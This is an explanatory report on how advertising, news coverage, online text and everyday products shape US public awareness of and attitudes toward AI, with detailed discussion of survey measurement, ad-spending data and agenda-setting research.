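# Public salience of AI: how advertising, news and online talk shape attitudes toward the technology

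## What public salience is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people once thought needed a human mind, such as holding a conversation, recognising a face or drafting a report. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, businesses have advertised AI heavily, journalists have covered it, and manufacturers have put it into search engines, phones and doorbells. Researchers in political science, communication and marketing study whether people who encounter AI more often come to care about it, like it, use it or oppose it.

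Their central concept is salience, which means how readily a subject comes to people's attention. It is a slippery one. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, found that political scientists use the concept more and more while leaving it underspecified and sometimes contradictory. Much of the confusion goes away once salience splits into awareness and issue importance, and once both stand apart from what people think of AI:

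- Awareness is how much people say they have heard or read about AI.
- Issue importance is how high people rank AI among the problems they want dealt with or vote on.
- Attitude is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable judgement of AI.
- Trust is confidence that AI, or those who build or regulate it, will act reliably and responsibly.

Attitude and trust are distinct, and one can change without the other. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. Between the two surveys, the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Respondents were probably judging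 the regulator, so their answers are poor evidence of whether they like AI.

A hypothetical 46-year-old insurance clerk in Ohio tells a pollster that she has heard a lot about AI, which comes up in her news, in television adverts and in office gossip. She is more concerned than excited about it, and she doubts that the government can control it. She also uses a chatbot every working day, because her employer has built one into the claims software and it saves her an hour. When the pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country, she says "the cost of living" and doesn't think to mention AI. Her answers and her behavior are consistent, but a journalist would report enthusiasm if they saw only her usage, or a backlash if they saw only her attitude.

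### From exposure to action

These measures can be arranged as stages of one possible process. People meet AI in adverts, news, conversation and products, which can make them aware of it. Awareness can make AI seem important, and people may then form a judgement that leads them to use AI, refuse it or demand rules for it. This is a sensible order for examining the evidence, but any stage can occur without leading to the next.

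People do not always notice their exposure to AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the AI summaries at the top of search results, 10% of US adults were not sure whether they had read one. Being aware of AI also does not necessarily make people consider it important. About half of US adults say they have heard a lot about AI, yet Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that only 2% named technology or AI as the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Agenda-setting theory addresses this link between awareness and importance. It holds that people tend to judge heavily covered subjects more important, but AI competes with other concerns, such as grocery bills.

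Considering AI important also doesn't show whether a person favours or opposes it. An investor who wants more data centres and a parent who wants chatbots out of schools may both put AI at the top of their lists. People can also form attitudes toward something without considering it important. Under the mere-exposure effect, they come to like a thing simply by encountering it repeatedly. Attitudes can also differ from behaviour, as with the clerk in Ohio, who dislikes what she uses.

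Interest in an issue can also lead to more exposure to news about it. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, says that heavy coverage can make an issue salient, but that news organisations also respond to what their audiences already want. Similarly, a person who has just started using a chatbot may begin to notice stories about chatbots.

### Asking people what matters

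Issue importance is the hardest of the four to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country today, a question George Gallup devised in the 1930s. Respondents answer in their own words, and the pollster then sorts the answers into categories. When Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 US adults this question in July, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology".

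That figure is easy to misread. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the question mixes up how much an issue matters to someone with how badly they think things are going. Wlezien's model can be written as

IP = b × |S − Q|

where b is the weight a person gives the issue (the weights across all issues add up to 1), S is what the person wants, Q is what policy or conditions deliver, and IP is the extent to which the issue is an important problem for that person. The "most important problem" is whichever issue has the highest IP.

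Suppose the clerk gives the cost of living a weight of 0.5, healthcare 0.3 and AI 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, her dissatisfaction is 8 for the cost of living, 6 for healthcare and 10 for AI. Multiplying each weight by her dissatisfaction gives 4.0, 1.8 and 2.0, so she names the cost of living, even though she is most dissatisfied with AI. If inflation eases and her dissatisfaction with the cost of living drops to 3, its score falls to 1.5 and AI becomes her most important problem, even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed. Wlezien found this kind of dependence on conditions in US data from 1973 to 2000, with more people naming the economy when economic indicators weakened.

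Asking people for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Respondents may also not be reporting their own priorities. Johns, in *Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections*, used 2005 election data to show that many respondents named issues prominent in the campaign even though they knew little about them and were not much influenced by them when voting. If the same holds for AI, a burst of coverage could lead more people to name it without making more people care about it. If people instead rate each issue separately, Good Authority points out, they can call every one very important.

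The format of the question also matters. In its July survey, Pew Research Center randomly split its sample in half and asked everyone which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about. One half answered in their own words, while the other picked from a closed list, which did not include AI.

| Issue | Open question (1,793 US adults) | Closed list (1,761 US adults) |
|---|---|---|
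| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | not offered |
| No answer (open question: also "don't know" or "not sure") | 27% | 2% |

The share choosing healthcare was almost five times as high in the half of the sample shown a list because the list reminded people of the issue and gave the quarter who had no answer ready something to choose. Issues left off a list get no such help, but a poll of US voters the same month suggests that this is not the only reason AI scores low. *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), from the US news outlet Puck, included AI in a list of 16 issues, and 2% made it their first choice, or 4% counting second choices.

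A stronger reason for caution is that the traditional question asks about "this country today". In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 US adults to four versions of the question in September 2009. With the traditional wording, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. The fourth version asked for the most serious future threat to the world "if nothing is done to stop it", and 25% named global warming or the environment, more than named any other subject. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% with the traditional wording to 10% with the fourth. A telephone survey two months later found a similar contrast, 2% against 21%. Many fears about AI also concern the future and the whole world, so the traditional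 question probably understates them too, though the climate result doesn't show by how much.

Blue Rose Research (2026), a US polling firm, placed AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. A small group that cares intensely about one issue can still have influence. Political scientists call such groups "issue publics", and Good Authority notes that their members are more likely to vote on the issue, donate and protest.

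### How much of a change is noise

Gallup's July survey had a margin of error of 4 points at the 95% confidence level. This means, roughly, that if Gallup drew many such samples, 95 in 100 would give a result within 4 points of the one it would get by interviewing every US adult in the same way.

Suppose that 50% of one such sample are concerned about AI, and that a year later 52% of a fresh sample are. Each figure has a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin for the change between them is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 4 points to a rise of nearly 8, so the surveys cannot distinguish the 2-point rise from no change. The gap would have to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. To detect a 2-point change, each survey would need a margin of about 1.4 points. That would take some 9,600 interviews each time, because margins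 shrink only with the square root of the sample size.

By the textbook formula, a purely random sample of 1,200 people would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,200), or 2.8 percentage points. Gallup's margin is wider because pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the total matches the population. Weighting increases sampling error, and *MOE*, a calculator from the US polling firm Langer Research Associates, adjusts for this. After the adjustment, Gallup's 1,200 interviews are about as precise as a purely random sample of 600.

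A real survey result closely resembles the invented example. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year before. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If the 2025 margin was similar, the margin of error for the two-point change was about 2.5 points, so a headline saying that concern had risen would have been unjustified.

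Estimates for small groups are much less precise. By February 2026, so few Americans had heard nothing about AI that Gottfried and colleagues surveyed only 127 of them. The margin of error for this group was 10 percentage points, which makes it difficult to compare them with everybody else. Sampling error is also only one kind of error, as Pew Research Center's *Understanding error bars in charts* warns. People who agree to take surveys may differ from those who refuse. In the February survey, 87% of the panel members invited took part, but the response rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it. Weighting corrects for known differences, such as age and education, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a dislike of answering questions on a screen.

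### When the question changes

Survey trends are less reliable when the question wording changes. Until 2025, Pew Research Center introduced its awareness question by explaining that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. In 2026, it dropped this introduction and asked only how much people had heard or read about AI (*Americans and AI Topline*, 2026). The share answering "a lot" went from 47% to 48%.

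That looks like a plateau, but respondents no longer see the old preamble describing what to think of as AI, so they rely on their own idea of it. For 29% of respondents in 2026, the first thing that came to mind was chatbots. Someone who had heard a lot about chatbots but nothing about speech recognition might have answered "a little" to the old question and "a lot" to the new one. The change in wording could therefore have masked a fall in awareness, or equally a rise. Pollsters can check for this by giving the old wording to half the sample and the new wording to the other half in the same week, but all 5,119 respondents in this survey got the new version. The earlier growth in awareness is not affected, because the preamble stayed the same from 2022 to 2025.

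Questions in other survey series have also changed over time. Pew Research Center introduced its question about concern and excitement with a preamble in 2021 but not in later surveys. In June 2025 the polling firm YouGov changed the question format for its *Most important issues facing the US*. Respondents used to rate each issue and then pick among those they had rated equally important, but now they choose from the whole list at once.

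### What each tool can show about cause

Most polling on AI uses repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time. These polls show the net change in a population, but not what caused it or who changed. If awareness and concern rise together, exposure to AI coverage may have caused the concern, or a wave of layoffs may have caused both the coverage and the concern. A 2-point rise in concern could mean that 2% of people became concerned, or that 22% did while 20% stopped being concerned.

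In a panel study, researchers interview the same people more than once, so they can separate those cases. They can also see whether a person used a chatbot before or after becoming more favorable toward AI, which rules out some explanations. They still can't rule out that something else, such as a new job, led to both the chatbot use and the more favorable view. Some people also drop out of panels, and repeated questions about AI may make those who stay notice it more. Surveys that use a standing panel do not always track individual change. Pew Research Center draws its samples from such a panel, but its published trends compare the totals of separate surveys.

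Other tools measure the advertising and news that people could have seen, whether or not they saw it. Ad-spending trackers log television and online adverts and estimate what advertisers paid. Because advertisers target receptive audiences, a link between spending and favourable attitudes may only reflect attitudes those audiences already held. Counts of news articles depend on the search terms and the outlets in the database, and a front-page investigation may count the same as a passing mention. If coverage rises before public concern does, media influence is one possible explanation, but the events in the news could also have worried people directly.

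Social-media sentiment scores come from software that classifies posts as positive or negative. The software can misread sarcasm. The scores also measure posts rather than public opinion, so a few prolific accounts, some of them automated, can outweigh thousands of people who read but don't post. A drop in the scores may mean that people changed their minds, that different people started posting, or that the platform changed its feed.

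Randomised experiments give the firmest evidence of cause. A researcher shows an AI advert to a randomly chosen half of the participants and a different advert to the rest, then compares their attitudes. The groups differ at the outset only by chance, which statistical tests can account for. Random assignment is why Yeager and colleagues could attribute the jump from 1% to 25% to wording. The results are harder to apply outside the study, because a participant who is paid to watch one advert attentively and answers questions two minutes later is in a very different position from someone who half-hears forty adverts over a football season.

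## How much AI people meet in advertising, news, feeds and products

Only partial measurements exist of how often an ordinary person comes across AI, and they were made with different aims. Market-research firms estimate what companies spend on adverts, academics search newspaper archives, and Pew Research Center has bought records of the web pages that 900 US adults opened in one month. The amounts vary greatly by channel. Advertising for AI is growing very fast but is still a small part of all advertising, while AI features in search engines and online shops reach most users of those services, including many who weren't looking for AI.

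### Television

OpenAI relied mainly on word of mouth until February 2025, when it bought its first Super Bowl advert. That year, OpenAI and four other AI companies together spent an estimated $333.6 million on linear television (scheduled channels rather than streaming apps) in the US, 43% more than in 2024. *OpenAI Reportedly Planning 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI War Intensifies* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the spending figures, citing the Wall Street Journal.

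The estimate comes from iSpot, a US firm that detects adverts on smart TVs and set-top boxes and scales up the counts to represent all US households. Marketing Brew (2026), an advertising trade newsletter, published iSpot's figures for individual companies up to April 20, 2026.

| Company | Linear TV, 2025 | Linear TV, January 1 to April 20, 2026 | 2026 figure as a share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
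| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million | 43% |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million | 98% |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million | 99% |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million | 56% |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million | 128% |

Those 110 days are 30% of a year, so every company in the table was ahead of its 2025 pace. Without Meta, which the Journal's total leaves out, the other four spent $333.6 million in 2025 and $202.1 million by April 20, or 61% of the earlier total. (The fifth company in the Journal's total is Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Since the other four account for the whole sum, Perplexity must have spent next to nothing on linear television.)

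At that pace the four would spend about $670 million in a full year, twice as much as in 2025. But the period includes the Super Bowl, when 30 seconds of airtime cost around $8 million. If each of the four bought a full minute, for $64 million in all, the remaining $138 million would better reflect their usual spending, and they would spend about $520 million over the whole year. That is still more than 50% above the 2025 total, which also included a Super Bowl.

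Some of this money may have gone on adverts for things other than AI. Marketing Brew says that Google's 2026 figure covers adverts for its AI products, but doesn't say the same of the figures for Meta and Microsoft, which also have many other products to advertise.

The company figures stop at April 20. For the television market as a whole, iSpot (2026) put national advertising at $20.46 billion in the first half of the year. Even if the five companies in the table had bought nothing more before July, their $266 million would be 1.3% of that. Car and general insurers spent $1.32 billion, about five times as much. No AI company was among the ten brands whose adverts appeared most often on linear channels, a list that runs from the insurer Progressive, with 1.27% of all impressions, to the tax software TurboTax, with 0.46%. (An impression is one showing of an advert to one person or household.)

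Linear figures also leave out streaming, a large part of what people now watch. Rijo (2026), in *Streaming takes 48.7% of US TV ad spend on 21.9% of impressions*, reported iSpot's comparison of 50 streaming apps with 187 linear channels between July and September. Streaming took nearly half the money but showed little more than a fifth of the adverts, because each showing cost over three times as much as on linear television. If AI companies split their budgets as other advertisers do, their total television spending is almost double the linear figure, but their adverts are shown only about 28% more often than linear figures indicate.

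How many AI adverts viewers see depends heavily on what they watch. Abdullahi reported that Anthropic advertised its chatbot, Claude, during professional football, professional basketball and college sport, and AI brands also advertised during the 2026 World Cup. A sports fan has therefore probably seen many more of these adverts than someone who watches daytime repeats.

### Digital advertising, and whether "saturation" is the right word

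Most published figures for adverts on websites, apps and social media come from Sensor Tower, a market-intelligence firm. It tracks both what AI companies spend to promote themselves and what any advertiser spends on adverts that mention AI. News reports sometimes confuse the two.

AI companies' own digital spending has grown even faster than their television spending. The five companies in the Journal's report spent an estimated $426 million on US digital adverts in 2025, more than three times their 2024 total. Sensor Tower (2025) found that US digital spending on adverts for generative AI apps, which produce text, images, audio or video, passed $200 million in the second quarter of 2025, more than double the figure a year before. Huang (2026) reported in *State of AI 2026*, a summary on Sensor Tower's blog, that US spending on such advertising more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.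 Anthropic's spending rose by 1,184%.

Adverts that mention AI are a much wider category, which includes adverts for a bank's "AI-powered" savings tool or a sleep app with an AI coach. According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), advertisers spent $1.3 billion on such adverts in the US from January to May 2026, 48% more than in the same months of 2025, which implies an increase of a little over $400 million. Huang's blog post summarising the report gives the $1.3 billion as a worldwide total for the first quarter, but this is probably wrong, because Sensor Tower's press release describes it as a US figure for January to May.

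The growth extends well beyond technology firms. Spending on adverts that mention AI rose by 165% in health and wellness and by at least 60% in financial services, in business and industrial goods, and in media and entertainment, according to EMARKETER's *Ad spend on AI-related creative tops $1.3 billion as adoption spreads* (2026). The 165% rise may have started from a small base, so health adverts may still mention AI less often than software adverts do.

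App makers also mention AI in their product descriptions. Sensor Tower counted more than 200,000 phone apps that do so, and projected that people worldwide would download such apps nearly 10 billion times in the first half of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier. Marketing Brew (2026), which covered the report, noted that some descriptions name a specific use, such as "AI tutor", and that launches of new generative AI apps have plunged since early 2023. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from ordinary apps that have added AI features, or have only added mentions of AI to their descriptions.

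Adverts that mention AI account for roughly 1% of US advertising spending, although writers often describe people's exposure to AI as saturation. IBISWorld's *Total advertising expenditure* (2026) estimated that US advertisers would spend $358.9 billion over the year, or about $150 billion in five months. The $1.3 billion for adverts that mention AI is 0.9% of that, before adding the linear television spending in the table above.

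The 1% figure is rough. IBISWorld's total includes direct mail, catalogues and sales promotions, while Sensor Tower's covers only digital adverts, so AI's share of the adverts on a phone screen must be higher. Sensor Tower's total also leaves out streaming television and billboards. But these gaps would have to be huge for AI advertising to count as saturation.

Impressions, the number of times an advert appears, measure exposure better than spending does. EMARKETER reported 166.6 billion in the five months, up 46%. Spread evenly over some 340 million US residents, that is about 490 each, or three a day. Many people scroll past without looking, but three a day is enough for most people to notice a few, even though they see far more adverts for other things.

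Digital platforms let advertisers target people by age, interests and browsing history, so a software developer may see thirty AI adverts a day and a retired farmer none. Public figures don't break exposure down that finely, but some are available by city. A Marketing Brew (2026) article on smaller advertising markets used Sensor Tower data to compare the first half of 2025 with 2026 up to June 20. Seattle's share of ChatGPT advert impressions rose from 2.4% to 4.6% and Boston's from 2.5% to 4.1%, while Miami's fell from 1.1% to 0.9%. Seattle and its suburbs hold between 1% and 2% of the US population, so impressions per person there in 2026 were at least twice the national average.

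Google and Anthropic also shifted some of their advertising between regions. Raleigh-Durham, in North Carolina, rose from 0.7% to 1.7% of ad impressions for Google's chatbot, Gemini, and Chicago rose from 5.5% to 6.1% of those for Anthropic's Claude. Both companies showed a smaller share of their adverts in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they are based. Sensor Tower interprets OpenAI's choices as an attempt to gain new users in places where fewer people have taken up chatbots.

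### Billboards and public transport

San Francisco has plenty of AI advertising, much of it outdoors. Harrison-Caldwell reported in the San Francisco Standard article *Demand from AI, tech, and finance companies drives billboard ad prices up* that AI adverts cover the city's buses and the walls of its underground stations. They also line the motorway from the airport. KQED (2026), a local public broadcaster, spoke to a school employee who sees them every day.

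Much of this advertising is for business software, and most passers-by are not supposed to understand it. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026), a story from the US radio network NPR, quotes slogans such as "Agents don't work without evals". (Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and evals are tests of how well an AI system works.) The head of marketing at Baseten, a start-up with adverts all over the city, told NPR that the company is selling to engineers, who know what the slogans mean. The billboards are for people who build and buy AI systems, and a chatbot company that wants new users has more to gain elsewhere. This helps to explain how San Francisco's billboards can fill with AI while the city's share of chatbot adverts falls.

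A prominent site on that motorway costs $200,000 to $250,000 a month, according to invidis' *OoH* (2026), and a short campaign in the New York subway costs around $1 million. The best San Francisco sites cost 20% to 30% more than before the pandemic, and EMARKETER's *FAQ on AI in OOH advertising* mentions increases of 40% at some locations. Revenue from billboard rentals in the city grew by about 30% between 2023 and 2025, NPR reported.

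Prices and revenue are poor measures of exposure, however. If two start-ups bid against each other for the same billboard, the rent goes up but the same drivers still see one advert. San Francisco is also a poor guide to the rest of the country. Adomni's *AI Is Fueling a New Era of Out-of-Home Advertising* (2026) cites an industry total of $2.12 billion for US outdoor advertising in the first quarter of 2026. Twenty-eight billboards at San Francisco's top price would make up 1% of that total but reach only the people who drive past them.

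Some of these adverts reach a wider audience because people photograph them and journalists write about them. In 2024 the San Francisco company Artisan put up billboards that read "Stop hiring humans". Its chief executive later said the company had meant to provoke angry talk online and get noticed. Someone in Ohio who has never been to California may well know the slogan, but no advertising tracker would record how they came across it.

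### News

The share of Wall Street Journal articles that mention both AI and risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. These figures come from a finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen collected 387,051 articles from the Journal's archive for those years and counted the ones that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one term from a list about risk. If the Journal published about the same number of articles every year, that would be one such article every three days in 2016 and eight a day in 2025.

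Not all of those eight articles are about AI and its dangers, because the AI term and the risk term can appear anywhere in the text. A report on a retailer's profits would count if it mentioned an AI chatbot in one paragraph and a business risk in another. On the other hand, requiring a risk term lowers the count by excluding articles that mention AI only as an opportunity. The Journal is also a business newspaper, so its readers may get more AI news than readers of a local paper.

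The trend is more reliable than the level because Shen applied the same lists to every year. But the trend probably overstates the growth in reporting about AI itself. As companies put AI into more products, more stories about those companies will mention it in passing, and a keyword search counts them all.

Broad search terms inflate the numbers further. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used a list of about forty terms to find AI stories in six countries. Most are specific, such as "ChatGPT" and "machine learning", but the list also includes "virtual reality", "automated system" and "weapons system". An article about a new fighter jet could match even if it were unrelated to AI. Researchers can remove such articles afterwards, but many published counts are the raw number of matches.

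That study ended up with 12,385 articles on AI risks, 64.5% of them from the United States. But 69 of the 105 news sites in the sample were American, so the US share doesn't show that Americans read the most about the subject. US and British sites published almost the same number on average, 116 and 117 articles each. The four Indian sites averaged 314, though they may be bigger.

Counting headlines is a stricter measure, since a story with AI in the headline is usually about AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, or about 56 a day. Coverage jumped in October 2024 and again in January 2025, around major developments in the field, then gradually declined towards mid-2025. So AI news comes in bursts, even though the long-run trend is upwards. Neither this count nor Shen's extends into 2026.

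These figures describe what journalists published, and people read only a little of it. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) studied the pages people visited, for Pew Research Center. They bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They retrieved the text of the pages, searched it for AI terms, and trained a model to separate passing mentions from pages that discussed AI at some length or showed that the visitor was interested in it.

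| What people visited in March 2025 | Any mention of AI | AI as a main subject or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Any web page (share of people) | 93% | 49% |
| A news page (share of people) | 52% | 8% |
| All page visits | 7% | under 0.05% |

In one month, about half of the participants opened a news page with an AI term somewhere on it, but only 8% opened a news article that discussed AI in depth. The term was often in a recommended headline at the side of the page or in a stock market story that named an AI company. Across all kinds of pages, visits to pages that only mentioned AI outnumbered visits to pages focused on it by at least 140 to one. Chapekis and colleagues limited their search to terms that people use almost exclusively for AI, so a broader list would have produced a bigger gap.

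The study covered only web browsers on devices that people had registered, which leaves out news apps, television and probably most work computers. Someone who reads the news in an app could have seen much more about AI than the study recorded. The data are also from March 2025, which is old for a subject that changes this quickly.

### Social media and text written by AI

Exposure to AI is harder to measure on social media than in news. Three-quarters of the people in the browsing study visited a social media page that mentioned AI, but many of those visits were to Facebook pages with a sidebar link to Meta's AI assistant. Meta was promoting its own product, and the link counted as a mention even if nobody on the page was discussing AI.

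The researchers couldn't see most of what people read on social media. Each user's feed is different, changes from minute to minute and usually requires a login, so a program that revisits the address later doesn't find the same posts. Counting posts about AI across a whole platform would avoid that problem, but a post with five million views would count the same as one with none. Without the platforms' data on which posts each user saw, outsiders can tell that people talk about AI online but not how much of that talk reaches an ordinary user.

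Feeds and websites also contain AI-written text, which can be about any subject. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about half a million English-language web pages through Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical differences between human and AI writing. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and were collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was over a third.

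The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Few of those pages can have been written by AI, so the false-alarm rate is probably around 1%, and false alarms can't explain much of the rise to 10%. The detector must also miss some AI text, which would make the true figure higher.

AI text is much more common on commercial sites. In samples from early 2026, a detection program flagged AI text on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov addresses, which belong mainly to US universities and government bodies.

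Other studies found very different shares because they counted different things. The marketing agency Graphite found that AI is the main author of about half of online news articles, blog posts and list articles, and that this share has barely moved for over a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Bestvater and colleagues counted every kind of page, including old ones still online, and found a share that keeps rising. The two results are compatible because if AI writes a steady half of new articles, its share of everything on the web will keep growing for years as new pages are added to the old ones.

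*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of some 186,500 recent newspaper articles. The researchers also examined more than 20,000 articles by ten veteran reporters, whom they chose because an AI detector had flagged several of their recent stories. Signs of AI in these reporters' work rose sharply only after ChatGPT came out.

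None of these percentages measures how much of what people read was written by AI. In a random sample of web pages, a spam blog that nobody visits counts as much as the front page of a national newspaper, and AI makes it cheap to produce pages that hardly anyone will see. When people do read AI text, they often don't know it, particularly if the publisher doesn't tell them, and then reading it doesn't make them any more aware of AI. Some readers do recognize the style, and they now have more clues. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes, which AI models use often, are about twice as frequent on recently published pages as they were in 2023.

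### AI in ordinary products

People can skip AI adverts and news, but it is harder to avoid a feature that a company has switched on for everyone, such as AI summaries in search results. In the browsing study, 58% of people made at least one search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. Only 10% searched for anything to do with AI, and 13% visited the website of a chatbot or similar tool. Most people who received an AI summary had therefore not searched for anything to do with AI.

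In a February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten US adults said they read these summaries and three in ten said they did not. The share who said they did is almost the same as the share in the browsing study, but the browsing data show that a summary appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone looked at it. The survey depends on people recognising a summary as AI and remembering that they read it.

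People also come across AI without looking for it when they shop online. Chapekis and colleagues found that 54% of participants opened a page mentioning AI on a major shopping site. Some of these pages advertised products with AI features. Others, especially on Amazon, included an AI-written summary of customer reviews, which shoppers can use to choose a product without thinking about AI.

About a third of US adults have a smart speaker at home, and about one in five have a video doorbell that uses AI. Roughly one in ten have a robot vacuum cleaner with AI features, and a similar share have a thermostat with AI features. For doorbells, vacuum cleaners and thermostats, Gottfried and colleagues first asked people whether they owned the device and then whether it had AI in it. The true shares could be higher, because owners who didn't know their device had AI would not have been counted, or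 lower, if people assume that anything with an app must use AI.

The survey also asked how often people think they interact with AI. Nearly four in ten said at least several times a day, including 7% who said almost constantly. Another three in ten said about once a day or several times a week, and about a third said less often. Some people in that last group are probably underestimating. Nearly everyone in the browsing study opened pages that mentioned AI, and the typical person among them did so 60 times in the month, about twice a day. Many of those mentions were only links at the edge of the page, which few people would remember when surveyed.

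## How attention turns into awareness and political importance

For more than fifty years, communication researchers have studied how media attention makes a subject politically important. Their main theory, agenda setting, began with a small study of one American town.

### How researchers tested agenda setting

In September and October 1968, during a presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They picked people who hadn't decided how to vote because they assumed campaign news would affect them most. Each voter named the main things the government should do something about, whatever the politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw also sorted political coverage by subject, using the newspapers, news magazines and television bulletins that reached the town. In their 1972 article *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass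 Media*, they reported a correlation between coverage and voters' concerns of 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

Those numbers rest on only five issues: foreign policy, law and order, public spending, welfare and civil rights. Two random rankings of the five would be identical, or differ only by a swap of two neighbouring issues, one time in 24. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not as unlikely as a correlation of 0.967 makes it seem. The study also compared totals for the whole group, so it didn't show that voters who read more about an issue cared more about it. Because it covered only one period, it can't separate cause from effect. Editors may have covered what their readers already cared about, or the Vietnam War and the riots of that year may have driven both the coverage and the concern.

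G. Ray Funkhouser examined that last possibility in 1973 by comparing a decade of US news magazines with Gallup polls and official statistics. Coverage of Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or more before the events did, and public concern followed the coverage more closely than the events.

Experiments gave firmer evidence on the direction of causation. In a 1982 article, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder described showing residents of New Haven, Connecticut, a week of secretly edited television news. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in US defence ranked defence second among eight national problems, up from sixth. In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers who saw extra stories about it. Extra stories about inflation made little difference, probably because viewers already ranked it near the top.

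In a field experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small US news outlets to publish stories on an agreed subject in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, the extra Twitter posts on that subject came to about 63% of a normal day's volume. This shows that even small outlets can change what people discuss, but post counts don't measure how important people consider a subject. None of these experiments dealt with AI.

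### Competition and direct experience

People can keep only a few problems in mind at once, so issues compete for attention. In 1992, Jian-Hua Zhu described agenda setting as a zero-sum game, in which one issue gains attention at the expense of others. Gallup lets people name more than one "most important problem", yet the answers in July 2026 added up to only 133%, or about 1.3 per person. Someone who starts to worry about AI will usually mention it to a pollster only if they stop mentioning something else.

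News coverage also matters less for things people can see for themselves, such as rising food prices. In 1978 Harold Zucker called such issues "obtrusive" and compared three of them (the cost of living, unemployment and crime) with three that most people know mainly from the news (pollution, drug abuse and energy shortages). For pollution, drugs and energy, television coverage tended to rise before public concern did. He found no such pattern for the three obtrusive issues.

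AI belongs in both of Zucker's groups. The insurance clerk in Ohio knows from her own work that a chatbot saves her an hour. She can't observe whether AI is wiping out jobs in other states or whether an AI system might one day escape human control, so she depends on journalists and other people to inform her. If Zucker is right, coverage should influence her views on those questions much more than her view of the chatbot.

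### Awareness rose quickly, then almost stopped

Awareness of AI grew steadily until 2025. Gottfried and colleagues report the full series of US adults' answers when asked how much they have heard or read about AI.

| Year | A lot | A little | At least a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 59% | 85% |
| 2023 | 33% | 56% | 90% |
| 2024 | 40% | 53% | 94% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 95% |
| 2026 | 48% | 48% | 96% |

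(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The share who had heard a lot rose by 7 points between surveys three times in a row, then by 1 point. Sampling error, about 2.5 points on a change between two such surveys, is too small to account for the slowdown. The new question wording omits the old description of AI, which could have hidden some growth. A ceiling explains part of the table, because the share who had heard "at least a little" can hardly rise above 96%. But it doesn't explain the slowdown in "a lot", since nearly half of adults could still move up from "a little".

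People may also have changed what they count as "a lot." Someone who came across an AI story every week in 2023 might have thought that was a lot. By 2026 the same person may hear about AI from colleagues every day and consider a weekly story very little.

Awareness of chatbots in particular has grown over a longer period. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of US adults who had heard a lot about them rose from 28% to 44%, and the share who had heard at least a little rose from 72% to 87%. Pew reports no figures for the months in between, so much of that growth could have come before the general slowdown.

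Americans probably became aware of AI mainly through news, conversation and the products themselves, rather than advertising. The leading AI companies advertised far more in 2025 than before, but general awareness then grew more slowly than at any point in the series. It had grown fastest when those companies advertised much less. However, the change of wording makes it impossible to rule out a late boost from adverts.

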